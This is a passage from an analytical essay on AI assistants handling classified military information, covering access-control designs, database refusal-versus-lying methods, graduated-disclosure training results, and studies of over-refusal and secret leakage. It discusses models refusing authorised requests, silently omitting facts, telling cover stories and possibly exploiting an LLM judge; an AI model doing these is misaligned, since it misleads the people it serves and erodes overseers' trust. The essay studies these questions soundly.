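These are good results for film reviews, but 0.62 is still better than guessing, and an agent's life might depend on the difference. The models also had only 117 million parameters. Segal and colleagues chose an old model so that its training data would not include the films. They did not test users with several kinds of access. Each answer also requires running two models.

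The most serious limit for an intelligence agency is that the two groups must share no secrets. Segal and colleagues think most organisations can meet this condition because their documents cover diverse topics. Intelligence compartments probably cannot meet it. The ambush warning, for example, might appear in the agent's file, in a threat assessment and in a plan to protect a general's visit, each in a different compartment. If both models learn the warning, the minimum does not protect it.

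### One model that holds everything

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against dividing a model's parameters at all, on the grounds that privileged knowledge and general ability are so entangled that separating them cleanly without damaging the model is nearly impossible. The alternative is a single model that contains all the knowledge and adjusts its answers to each user's permissions.

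Such a model would be the most useful option for people with wide access, because it could connect a report in H with one in K. It would also break the *-property every time it answered the planner, leaving its own behaviour as the only protection. Jayaraman and colleagues tried the simplest version, a prompt telling the model what to keep from whom, and found it ineffective. Training the model to hold back is a more serious option, but anyone who found the right question could still extract any secret in the model, and a spy like Robert Hanssen would have had years to look for it.

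### Secrets that no document states

All four designs assume that a secret is contained in some document, but an adversary can also piece together sensitive facts from harmless items released bit by bit. Wallin raised this "aggregate" effect as a concern about the ACME pilot.

The planner's assistant could do the same thing by accident. Suppose it can read a notice moving a surgical team to a town beside route B, a booking for a drone over the road on Thursday morning, and a timetable that keeps the intelligence staff's own vehicles off the road that day. Each is Secret and outside any compartment, so the access rule lets the planner read all three, and their combined label is the same. Yet together they suggest that the army expects an attack, and perhaps that it has a source. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation when it reveals something that its unclassified parts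 do not, but somebody has to notice the connection first. A model that searches thousands of logs for every question could find in seconds a connection that might take a person days.

Ordering the assistant to withhold such a conclusion from the planner would be a mistake. The planner is entitled to every file behind it, and a careful colleague could have worked it out. The order would also make an assistant that had nothing to hide conceal a danger from the people facing it. The planner's reaction could still expose the agent, but the security staff's remedy is to restrict the timetable, since anyone with access to it could draw the same conclusion without the assistant.

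### What each design does to honesty

A model that never receives a fact cannot conceal it, but the planner may still mistake a partial answer for a complete one. The answer "I have no reports of threats to route B" is true of the model but false of the system, because the library holds such a report. The planner cannot be expected to know which of the two "I" refers to. The answer would be accurate if it covered only the documents the planner may see, although how an assistant should word this is a separate question.

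| Design | Where the ambush report is | How it could reach the planner | What the planner may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each enclave | On another network, if the enclaves divide the data that way | Someone copies it across | The Secret network has everything relevant |
| Retrieval filtered by label | In a shared library | Someone gives it the wrong label | The search covered every document |
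| Component for each compartment | In an adapter that stays off for the planner | The login system switches on the wrong adapter | The model has learned all that the army knows about the route |
| One model trusted to hold back | In the model itself | The model slips, or someone tricks it | The model has told the planner what it knows |

DOMBA is harder to judge. In the route B example, "open" might score 40 with the model that learned of the ambush and 50 with the other. Its combined score of 40 is far higher than the 2 for "attacked", so the system would probably write that route B will be open on Thursday, even though one of its two models has learned otherwise. Nobody programmed the system to lie, but the planner would receive the same false reassurance as from an assistant that lied.

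Of the four options, only a model trusted to withhold the secret could recognise that this omission might kill someone and warn of it, or knowingly deceive the planner about it. Filtered retrieval is the better default for most agencies, with any training limited to data that everyone on the enclave may read. Adapters may suit a few large compartments whose members rarely belong to other compartments.

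None of this warns the planner, but the access rule forbids only reading upward, not reading downward. Engineers could therefore run a second assistant inside compartment H, where it may read every convoy plan as well as the ambush report. When it finds a conflict, it alerts the deconfliction officer, who is read in and can tell the planner "not that route". A person then decides what leaves the compartment, and the planner's own assistant has no secret to keep from the planner. This works only if the software sends every plan to H automatically and the officer sees the alert before Thursday.

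## Deciding what the system says when it may not tell

An assistant that cannot see the ambush report must still tell the planner something about route B, and its wording affects whether the planner mistakes a partial search for a complete one. If the assistant can see the report, its wording can also expose the agent. Database researchers worked on both problems for decades before language models existed. Because their systems handled yes-or-no questions and fields in a table, the researchers could prove which replies were safe. Some of those proofs show that a few well-chosen refusals or lies may not be enough to keep a secret.

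### Separate records for separate clearances

Suppose intelligence staff enter "ambush expected" as Thursday's status for route B in a database that the planner also uses. The planner sees an empty field and types "open". If the database rejects the entry, the planner learns that the field holds a secret, but if it overwrites the field, the warning is lost. Many designs therefore keep both entries, each with its own security label, and show users only the ones they may read. This is called polyinstantiation, a term from SeaView, a 1980s project to design a database for users with different clearances.

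Ravi Sandhu and Sushil Jajodia, of George Mason University, spent several years on what the lower entry should contain. In their running example, readers without a clearance see a record that the starship Enterprise is exploring Talos, while readers with a Secret clearance also see a second record that it is spying on Rigel. The first record might be a cover story or an honest entry by someone who did not know about the spying mission, and the database does not show which.

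Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Restricted Polyinstantiation or How to Close Signaling Channels Without Duplicity*, argued that a database can keep such secrets without giving users false information. Someone with Secret access first marks the lower field "restricted" and then enters the true destination at the Secret level. Ordinary users cannot overwrite the field or mistake it for missing data, but they do learn that the destination is secret. Sandhu and Jajodia (1991), in *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets*, accepted this because a trusted person decides each time to reveal that much, and malicious software could exploit it only by manipulating real people. They also warned in the earlier paper that wrongly marking every flight's destination as restricted could ground the whole fleet.

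Sandhu and Jajodia later made room for cover stories in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*. Under their proposed rules, the database creates a second version of a field only when a user who can see both versions explicitly asks for one. Each level gets at most one record for each ship, and other fields can still be marked "restricted". A person chooses to create the cover story, and the database stores it, so every reader at that level sees the same version. People with higher access see it next to the truth. A language model that makes up a bridge repair during a conversation offers none of these safeguards, and it may tell the next planner something different. But the safeguards were a proposed design, and Sandhu and Jajodia admitted that there was little if any experience of using such databases.

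Polyinstantiation also creates a problem for the filtered retrieval described earlier. If an officer stores the false statement "bridge closed for repairs" as the Secret-level record for route B, the filter will pass it to the planner's assistant, which will repeat it as fact. The army will then have lied to its own planner, even though the model did not lie. An agency that wants honest answers therefore needs a rule about which false records its library may contain, as well as rules for the model.

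### When a refusal gives the secret away

Labels on records do not stop a user from combining several permitted answers to infer a secret. Controlled query evaluation deals with this by checking each answer just before the user gets it. An administrator lists the secrets, and the system keeps a log of what the user presumably knows, including every earlier answer. A program called the censor adds the true answer to the log and tests whether a secret now follows from the log. If one does, the system refuses to answer or lies.

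Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusal in *Answering queries without revealing secrets* (1983). Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied databases that may lie in *Foundations of secure deductive databases* (1995). Biskup and Bonatti put lying, refusal and combinations of the two into one framework in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*.

Much of this work treats a "potential secret" as harmful only if it is true. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, gives the example of a job applicant who may have cancer. The system must hide the illness, but it may tell anyone that a healthy applicant is healthy.

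Under the same rule, the system would refuse to answer about route B if there were a warning and otherwise say that there was none. A planner who knows the rule could then infer from a refusal that there is a warning. To keep the secret, the system must also refuse when there is no warning, even though a truthful "no" would have been harmless.

Real databases are incomplete, so a third possible answer is "I don't know". The system can then choose which of two harmless cases gets the same response as a query that threatens the secret. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) presents both options. Both are safe by the paper's definition, because a user who gets a refusal can never be certain that the secret is true.

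The two options can differ greatly in practice. Suppose planners ask 1,000 questions about routes, and a compartment holds a warning for 40 of them, a report that rules out an attack for 10, and nothing for the other 950. If the system refuses whenever the compartment holds either a warning or a report ruling out an attack, it refuses 50 times, and 40 of those refusals (80%) conceal a warning. A planner or a spy could reasonably infer a warning from a refusal. If the system instead refuses whenever there is a warning or no information, it refuses 990 times, and only 4% of the refusals conceal a warning. That protects the agent, but the system answers only 10 of the 1,000 questions. The mathematical guarantee prevents people from being certain of a secret, but not from making a good guess, so an agency should also work out what a refusal would suggest to someone who knows how common the secrets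 are.

Even "I don't know" can reveal a secret. Suppose planners know that the army logs patrols on every road except those where a secret operation is under way. If the assistant replies that it has no patrol data for route B, it reveals that an operation is under way there. For this reason, the censor that Biskup and Weibert designed sometimes withholds the fact that the database lacks an answer.

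In the convoy case, refusal has the great advantage that every answer the planner does get is true, though there are fewer of them. Biskup and Weibert name military applications, and hospitals where staff are choosing a medicine, as places where this reliability can matter.

### When one lie contradicts another

Lying seems to avoid the problem, because the user does not notice that anything is missing. Suppose the system must protect two potential secrets, that the armed group will attack route B on Thursday and that it will attack route C on Thursday. Only the first is true. The planner asks three questions:

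1. Will the group attack route B or route C? The true answer is yes. It does not reveal which route, so the system says yes.
2. Will it attack route B? A truthful yes would reveal a secret, so the system says no.
3. Will it attack route C? The planner can already deduce from the first two answers that it will. If the system says no, it contradicts itself and exposes a lie. If it says yes, it announces an attack that nobody has planned.

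Researchers call this a "hopeless situation". To avoid it, a lying system must protect the disjunction of its secrets from the first question onwards, meaning the statement that at least one of them is true. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, give the test as

*log* ∪ {*true answer*} ⊨ *s₁* ∨ *s₂* ∨ … ∨ *sₙ*

where *s₁* to *sₙ* are the potential secrets, ∨ means "or" and ⊨ means "logically implies". If the test succeeds, the system gives the opposite of the true answer. The planner's first question therefore gets a no, and so do the other two. Biskup and Bonatti proved in 2001 that this method keeps the secrets.

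This method is dangerous for the drivers. To avoid contradicting itself later, the system has to tell the planner at the start that neither route faces an attack. The problem grows as the list of secrets gets longer. If every known threat in the area is secret, the system also has to answer no to "Is there a threat on any road this week?" Working out the answers can be hard too. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proved that secure answering in yes-or-no dialogues is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

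A system can also mix the two methods, lying when a safe lie is available and refusing only when every possible answer would give a secret away. It refuses in those cases whatever the truth is, so the refusal reveals nothing. The table compares the three approaches. Each of the last two rows is a separate conversation in which the planner has asked nothing else.

| Planner's question | Truth | Refusal only | Lying only | Mixed |
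|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on B or C? | Yes | Yes | No (false) | Yes |
| Then: attack on B? | Yes | Refuses | No (false) | Refuses |
| Then: attack on C? | No | Refuses | No (true) | Refuses |
| Attack on B, asked alone | Yes | Refuses | No (false) | No (false) |
| Attack on C, asked alone | No | Refuses | No (true) | No (true) |

With mixing, the system no longer has to protect the disjunction, so it can truthfully confirm that one of the two routes is dangerous. It can also give the true answer about route C in the last row, where a system limited to refusals would have to refuse. But the planner cannot tell the true "no" about C from the false one about B, so the extra answers are of very little use to someone who must choose a road.

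Current research tries to delay the deception. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that answers honestly for as long as possible, a property known as the "longest honeymoon". After that, it silently omits true answers but never adds false ones. Bonatti and colleagues favour this approach partly because people probably ask their most important questions first. But a convoy planner may well check bridges and fuel before asking about the enemy, and by then the honest answers would have given the planner good reason to trust the system.

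### What the proofs assume

All these methods have to work against an opponent who knows the list of potential secrets and how the censor works, and lacks only the facts. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues compare this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. They point out that the attacker could be an insider who designed the system.

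A spy who has studied the system knows that it denies an attack on route B whether or not one is coming, so they learn nothing from the denial. Lying therefore keeps the secret from this spy no better than refusing to answer in every case would. The lie deceives only people who do not know the rules, and in an army most of them would be ordinary planners and drivers.

The log is another weak point, because it must cover everything the user knows, including what they hear from colleagues. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues treat several users as one person who asks all of their questions. The planner and the neighbouring unit would then share a log, and an answer to one could force the system to refuse the other.

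Someone also has to write down every secret for the censor. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) applies the idea of a censor to systems that answer questions in ordinary language, and warns that the central file of secrets would be a highly desirable target. Its prototype stored the file as plain text. Because the censor has to read the secrets to hide them, it needs the same trust as a model that holds everything.

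None of the proofs carries over directly to a language model, because its answer may be several paragraphs long, and a cautious tone or an odd gap can reveal as much as a yes. But their logic still applies, so the system must act the same way in enough cases where it has no secret as it does when it has one.

### What the assistant can tell the planner

An open refusal or a non-confirming answer about route B therefore protects the agent only if every route gets the same reply, and even then users may infer something from it. *Glomarization FAQ*, a forum post on refusing to confirm or deny things, concedes that such replies usually make people more suspicious. Its author published the explanation in advance to show that the policy predated any particular question. An agency could likewise explain the reply to planners before they ask about a route.

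A less drastic option is for the assistant to answer the rest of the question and add a notice of withholding, which states that the answer may be incomplete because of access rules. But the notice leaks information badly if it appears only when the system has hidden something. The blog post *Hidden search results* describes how an attacker could exploit this in a database of software bugs where some reports are closed to the public. The attacker searches for titles beginning with "a", then "b", and so on. When the notice appears for "b", the attacker tries "ba" and "bb", and after a few hundred more searches has the whole title.

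A standing notice avoids this by appearing on every answer to every user. Suppose 4% of routes have a hidden warning. The notice appears whether or not there is one, so by Bayes' rule

P(*warning* | *notice*) = P(*notice* | *warning*) × P(*warning*) / P(*notice*) = 1 × 0.04 / 1 = 0.04

and the planner's estimate for route B does not move. The notice corrects a general mistake, the belief that the assistant has searched everything, without pointing to any particular route.

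The identical notice works only if the rest of the answer doesn't vary with the secret either. If an assistant writes warmly about routes A and C but curtly about B, it reveals the warning even though the notice is the same. Filtered retrieval makes this much easier to avoid, because a model that has never received the report will write the same answer whether or not the report exists. A model that has received it would have to write as if it hadn't. The practical rule for such a model is never to call any route "safe", because withholding that word from route B alone would hint at the warning.

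The assistant should also describe the records it searched instead of saying "I have no reports". A reasonable reply would be: "Patrol logs up to Tuesday show no attacks on route B, and its bridges can carry your vehicles. Your access does not cover all reporting. This notice appears on every answer. Submit any route to the deconfliction officer before you commit to it." Every sentence is true, and the last one sends the planner to a person who can act on the ambush report.

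The agency could also put a number in the notice. In the hypothetical year of 1,000 routes described earlier, the assistant gave 95% confidence and 92% of the routes proved safe. If someone with full access supplied the 92% figure, the assistant could use it for every route that looks clear and would then be well calibrated on average. It would still be 72 percentage points too confident about the 40 routes with hidden warnings, and the planner could not learn from any notice whether this Thursday's route was one of them. In some places, the overall figure might itself be secret.

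### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Two of the companies that have supplied models for government work publish rules on keeping confidences. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The versions issued in 2025 told models not to mislead users, including by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change a user's understanding. OpenAI made an exception for protected information. A model could give an incomplete answer or decline to acknowledge that the information existed, but it could not lie by claiming that the information did not exist.

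Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by deliberately creating false impressions through true statements or selective framing. Claude may decline to reveal information. But it should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and this applies whatever the organisation deploying it has ordered.

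Both sets of rules would forbid the invented bridge repair and the false denial. They differ more on silent omission. OpenAI's exception allows an incomplete answer about route B, while Anthropic's ban on selective framing seems to forbid a model that has read the ambush report from listing only the route's good points. Anthropic's rule about telling users what Claude cannot help with is also hard to follow here, because saying "I can't help with route B" exposes the secret. An assistant could satisfy the rule by telling every planner that it cannot judge whether any route is free of threats.

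Neither document clearly extends to classified work. Anthropic limits its constitution to its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models for US national security customers, which it said refuse less often when working with classified material. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contained no separate rules for classified systems. An agency should therefore not assume that the public rules describe the model it is buying. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, so for its planners Anthropic's rules are now mainly an example of what a supplier can promise. Both companies revise these documents, so buyers should check the current wording.

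### Whether an assistant should tell its own side a cover story

Serious arguments support letting an assistant tell cover stories to its own side. Saying "the bridge is closed" moves the convoy off route B without hinting at an attack, which neither a standing notice nor a refusal can do. Biskup and Weibert concede that the main disadvantage of refusal is that the user notices it at once. If a program's existence is secret, that alone may do the damage. Human officers sometimes have authority to mislead cleared colleagues, and an assistant that only repeats an approved story would be doing nothing new. People who join an army might also agree, if asked in advance, that a rare lie is acceptable to save an agent's life. Sandhu and Jajodia's rules show how an agency could keep such lies few, recorded and visible to people with higher access.

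A deconfliction officer can usually give the same protection as a cover story without lying. The cover story protects better only if the officer's refusal would itself raise suspicion, which is less likely if the officer also settles everyday conflicts.

Cover stories are also easier to catch than omissions. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* notes that people are better at detecting lies when they can check them against another source, but they cannot check a fact they have never heard of. A planner who discovers that the bridge is open will wonder why the system lied about this road on this day, and will learn more than a refusal would have revealed.

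A maintenance unit that reads about the damaged bridge may also send a repair crew to route B on Thursday, into the ambush. The censor's test doesn't cover this risk, because it checks whether an answer reveals a secret and not what people will do if they believe the answer.

Soldiers accept that others will keep things from them, but that doesn't mean they accept false information about the road they are about to drive on. This weakens the argument from consent. The drivers in the convoy never spoke to the assistant, and nobody told them that its answers might include cover stories.

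The argument from human precedent fails for a different reason. An officer with permission to tell one story tells it to a few people and can see how they react. A model with general permission to deceive could tell thousands of users stories that no officer has read. Separately, training a model to deceive may affect its honesty elsewhere.

An assistant should therefore never invent a cover story for people on its own side. If a commander insists on one, a named officer should write it, record it with an expiry date, and warn anyone who might act on it, starting with the engineers. That officer would also have time to call the planner and rule out route B instead.

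## Training a model to answer according to clearance

An agency can keep the ambush report out of the planner's model, and for compartmented secrets it usually should. But many documents mix facts for different readers in one paragraph, and a filter that drops the paragraph also drops what the planner needs. The agency can instead give a model the whole document and train it to withhold what a user isn't cleared to know. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called graduated disclosure, in which the model gives each user as much detail as their role allows, rather than either answering or refusing.

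### How graduated disclosure works

The team invented 100 company records and split each into eight layers, from a public description up to board decisions. An intern may have layer 1, a business analyst layers 1 to 3, a department manager layers 1 to 6, and an executive all eight. Another model then rewrote each record as continuous prose with the layers mixed together. Training repeats these steps over thousands of questions:

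1. The model receives the whole record, a question and the user's role, which the surrounding software sets.
2. It writes four different answers. Each has a reasoning part, which may mention secrets, and a separate part for the user.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-Nano, acts as a judge and scores how well the detail in each answer suits the role.
4. The judge also compares each answer with a list of the facts that this role may not have, and the answer loses points for each one it reveals.
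5. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely.

The central part of the score for detail is the routing reward. It gives points for the share of an answer that the user is authorised to have and takes points away for the rest:

*R* = α × *M*(authorised) − β × *M*(unauthorised)

The two shares, *M*, add up to 1. Srivastav and colleagues set α to 2.0 and β to 1.2. An answer to the convoy planner scores 2.0 if everything in it is within the planner's access. If a tenth of the answer is the ambush warning, it scores 2.0 × 0.9 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 1.68. The team made α larger to favour useful disclosure over caution, but this probably has no effect. Because the shares add up to 1, the formula reduces to 3.2 × *M*(authorised) − 1.2, and the fixed 1.2 cancels out when training compares four answers to the same question.

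Losing 0.32 points is a mild penalty for a sentence that could get an agent killed, so the leak penalty matters more. For each forbidden fact that the judge finds, the penalty is

*P* = −3.0 × (0.85 × *c* + 0.15 × *m*)

where *c* is the judge's confidence from 0 to 1, and *m* is 1.0 for an exact disclosure, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. If the judge is certain, copying the warning costs 3.00 points, rewording it costs 2.96, and hinting at "trouble on route B midweek" costs 2.82. The model therefore gains almost nothing by disguising a leak.

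Other parts of the reward keep the model from giving everyone the same bland answer. For example, an executive's answer loses points if it has fewer than 12 figures, and an intern's loses points if it has more than four.

### How much the trained models leaked

The leak rate is the share of answers that reveal at least one fact the user is not authorised to have. Srivastav and colleagues trained three open models this way and compared them with the same models given a prompt that explained the disclosure policy. They also ran tests on 2,114 adapted clinical records, with six layers of information and three hospital roles.

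| Model and data | Leak rate with a prompt | Leak rate after training | Correctness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, company | 46.52% | 6.28% | 96.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, company | 42.56% | 14.76% | 94.98% |
| Gemma-3-12B, company | 48.91% | 16.56% | 93.65% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, clinical | 58.05% | 9.74% | 94.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clinical | 45.22% | 38.36% | 85.79% |
| Gemma-3-12B, clinical | 52.60% | 27.20% | 92.54% |

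Qwen improved a lot, but Llama barely improved on the clinical records, so an agency cannot assume the method will work on whichever model it buys. About 72% of Qwen's remaining clinical leaks were approximations rather than exact facts. Leaking an approximate blood test result may be tolerable, but leaking an approximate ambush warning would still endanger the agent.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did worse than a prompt. On the company records, the fine-tuned Qwen leaked 55.69% of the time, apparently because every example either gave full detail or refused, and none gave a partial answer. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from November 2025, leaked 17.92% of the time with only a prompt. When GPT-5.1 filtered the untrained Qwen's answers, the rate was 10.42%. Newer models may do better still without special training.

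The team also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the leak penalty, Qwen's leak rate on the company records rose to 31.20%. Without the whole reward for suitable detail, the rate was 29.84%, and answers averaged 50 to 60 words for every role from intern to executive. Removing only the routing reward gave a leak rate of 13.77%. Removing any of several smaller parts hardly changed the leak rate, but the amount of detail no longer rose steadily with the user's role.

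GPT-4.1-Nano judged the model's answers in both training and testing, so the model could have learned to exploit that judge's errors. This does not seem to explain the main result. A judge from another company, Mistral, measured a leak rate of 4.45% for the trained model, and a panel of three people agreed with the original judge on 29 of 30 sampled answers. Two more training runs gave leak rates of 4.55% and 7.31%.

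### What a 6.28% leak rate means in use

A planner may ask an assistant dozens of questions in a week. If each answer had an independent 6.28% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 50 questions would be

1 − (1 − 0.0628)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.96

To bring that down to 1%, the leak rate would have to be about 0.02%, roughly 300 times lower than the trained model achieved.

The average also makes the model look safer than it is. The test questions were split equally among the four roles, and executives may see everything, so the model has nothing to leak to them. The leak rate for the other three roles must therefore average about 6.28% × 4/3 = 8.4%. At that rate, a user has an even chance of seeing a leak after eight questions and a 99% chance after 50.

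In practice, leaks are unlikely to be independent. If a few records cause most of them, a user who never asks about those records is less likely to see a leak than the formula suggests, but a spy who finds one can keep asking about it. Every test record also contained something to hide from everyone below executive level, whereas only 40 routes had a secret warning in the hypothetical year of 1,000 route questions. At a leak rate of 8.4%, the model would reveal about three of those 40 warnings, and each leak could get an agent killed.

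When Srivastav and colleagues told the trained Qwen to use no more than 50 words, its leak rate fell to 2.42% and its correctness stayed above 95%. This precaution is easy to apply, but at that rate 50 questions would still give about a 71% chance of at least one leak.

### Whether users learn that something is missing

The scoring counts an answer as correct if it leaves out details but stays consistent with the record, so a correctness score of 96.39% does not mean that users got the information they needed. "The road is paved and its bridges can carry your vehicles" would pass, even if the record also contained the ambush report. The main combined score counts an answer as appropriate if it is correct and leaks nothing, so an answer that omits information without saying so can still count as appropriate.

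The team's published sample answers show this happening. When asked about the next steps in a hiring plan, the model tells the executive about 30 new hires, 15 replacements and severance for 11 people losing their jobs. It tells the analyst that the company is reviewing its hiring to attract and retain talent, and it tells the intern that the human resources team is working on the plan and will keep everyone updated. It doesn't tell the analyst or the intern that the answer leaves anything out, and the analyst could easily conclude that nobody is being dismissed.

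In the clinical example, someone asks whether a patient has any test results. The model openly refuses to give administrative staff the results, but confirms that the patient has had several tests. It also refuses support staff, but tells them that some of the tests were looking for a possible brain tumour, which is most of what a curious colleague would want to know.

The difference probably comes from how the team decided which questions the model should refuse. For the company records, it should refuse only if the question contains a word such as "confidential", "board" or "salary" and the user lacks access to the top two layers. For administrative staff at the hospital, "test result" was one of the trigger terms. Users are therefore more likely to learn that something is missing if they already suspect it and ask directly. The question "Is route B safe on Thursday?" contains no such word,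 so a model trained this way would tend to give the planner a partial answer with no sign that anything was left out.

An agency could fix part of this outside the model by having software add the same standing notice to every answer. It could also change the reward so that an answer loses points when a reader would draw a false and dangerous conclusion from it. Srivastav and colleagues did not try this, and it would conflict with the leak penalty whenever the only way to correct the planner's mistake is to reveal the warning. (Whether rewarding omissions makes a model less honest in other work is a separate question.)

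### Why military access is harder

Each company role can see everything that the role below it can see, and more. Compartments can't be ranked this way. One officer may be read into compartment H and another into K, and neither has more access than the other. The routing reward could handle this, because it needs only a list of what each user may have. Much of the rest of the reward could not, because it sorts information into three bands of rising sensitivity and favors longer answers with more figures for more senior people. Engineers would have to write a target for each combination of compartments, which is also a problem with separate models and adapters. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test roles that can't be ranked.

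Other research suggests that models have difficulty when several access rules interact. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) notes that even GPT-4.1 struggled with such cases on OrgAccess, a test built from invented company hierarchies.

Training also fixes the disclosure policy. When a person moves to another role, the software only has to send the model the new role. But if an agency opens a new compartment or decides that analysts may now see patrol routes, it has to retrain the model, which took 24 to 30 hours for Qwen. With filtered retrieval, the agency only has to change a label or a list.

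The method also assumes that nobody can forge the user's role, and it leaves logins and protection against manipulated prompts to other systems. The team did test users with an intern's access who claimed more authority. The trained Qwen leaked in at most 8 of 100 cases for each kind of claim, while the prompted version leaked in up to 73. But the trained Llama and Gemma were much less resistant to text meant to override their instructions directly.

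Like a database censor, the judge used in training has to read every secret it protects. The team used a commercial model over the internet, which was acceptable because the secrets were invented hiring plans. An intelligence agency would have to run the judge inside the enclave and label the list of forbidden facts and the model's reasoning logs as strictly as the secrets themselves.

These limits make graduated disclosure a poor way to protect a compartment. It makes more sense as an extra safeguard among people who could all lawfully see the documents but do not all need every detail. A leak among them would break the need-to-know rule without exposing an agent.

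### When authorised users are refused

Training that punishes leaks can also make a model withhold information from people who are entitled to it. This could be just as dangerous for the convoy, because an intelligence officer who is read into H needs the full ambush report.

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested whether models could follow simple rules about staff records. Employees may see their own data, supervisors may see data on the people they manage, and human resources may see everyone's. GPT-4o correctly answered 84% of ordinary authorised requests but only 59% of those from supervisors. Some of these failures were wrong or badly formatted answers rather than refusals, and the models are now old. A follow-up, *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on nearly 31,000 correct answers.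 Its success rate rose from 15% to 57% on unauthorised requests but fell from 92% to 89% on supervisors' requests. A larger version's success rate on supervisors' requests fell from 99% to 85%. The small model also lost 9.3 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of general reasoning, so training a model to restrict access can make it worse at other tasks.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested access rules closer to compartments. It is set in an invented consulting firm where only the staff assigned to a client may use that client's files. The benchmark has 135 pairs of tasks, such as emailing a contact list. The tasks in each pair differ only in one fact about who is asking or what they are allowed to do. The model should carry out one and refuse the other, and a model that always refuses scores zero.

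Ten frontier models refused 86% of unauthorised requests on average when the software gave them each document's author and the user's permissions, up from 40% without that information. But they still failed 37% of authorised requests, about the same as before. In 22% of the 500 failures that Siu and colleagues examined, the model refused because the material looked sensitive, without mentioning the user's permissions. Some failures happened for other reasons, such as running out of turns.

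Ordinary access-control software can block every forbidden action, but it cannot stop a model from refusing permitted requests. Such refusals could be a worse problem on a classified network, because almost everything there looks sensitive. For example, if an assistant refused to help the intelligence officer because the ambush report mentions an agent, it would protect the secret but let the convoy drive into the ambush.

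### Secrets that show through in other writing

Graduated disclosure penalises facts that a judge can find in an answer, but a secret can also influence what a model writes about other subjects. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

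The stories never contained the secret word, but they often reflected its meaning. A model whose word was "violin" described an old stringed instrument and a bow. The reader chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. The reader's accuracy was 42% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, slightly but significantly below chance. These two models' secrets seem to have affected their stories too, but in a way that misled the reader.

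Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. Given up to 20 guesses, readers had named the word in 45 of 210 stories before this stronger instruction, and they named it in only 2 afterwards. But the models now avoided the secret so strongly that the avoidance became a clue. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. In the two-story test, only DeepSeek ended up near chance. GPT-5.4's score fell to 9%, so anyone who knew about the instruction and reversed each choice would have been right 91% of the time.

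Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a secret word can give it away. When told to hide its word, the model set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader with the whole set could have picked out that secret by noticing the missing lighthouse.

More capable models may leak more. The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but the 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%. Telling models to concentrate on a decoy word reduced leakage in some of them. With Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell to 51%, but the decoy was detected 71% of the time. An intelligence agency using this method could therefore mislead users without intending to.

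The form of the writing greatly affected how much leaked. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets. Leakage from essays with a fixed five-paragraph structure stayed close to chance for every model tested except Llama 4.

These findings all concern single words in creative writing, where the prompt contained little besides the secret. Holtzman and West caution that real confidential information is different and that more constrained tasks may leak less. A secret has much less room to influence a factual answer about bridge weights. But *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) also found that secrets can shape ordinary answers even when a model refuses to reveal them, and that firmer secrecy instructions made some models leak more.

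The risk is greatest when staff use the same assistant for open-ended writing. An instructor might ask for a fictional training exercise, and a model that holds the ambush report might set it on a paved road on a Thursday. A model with access to compartmented reports should not write open-ended material for people outside the compartment, and anything it does write for them should be short and follow a fixed form.

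## Whether trained withholding spreads beyond its orders

Training a model to leave the ambush report out of the planner's answer teaches it that a good answer can be incomplete. The agency wants such omissions only for certain users and certain facts. It does not want the model to leave a failed search out of its report to a commander, or to give an inspector the same incomplete account it gave the planner. Nobody has shown whether training can teach the authorized omissions without encouraging the others, and researchers designed most of the relevant experiments to study something else.

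### The argument and its evidence

Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu set out the worry in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The paper is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the objectives people intend.

CNAS starts from the premise that national security work routinely requires withholding information from people without the right clearance and deceiving others to protect operations. Withholding is clearly necessary. Deception is also needed against enemies, but there is much less need to deceive the system's own users.

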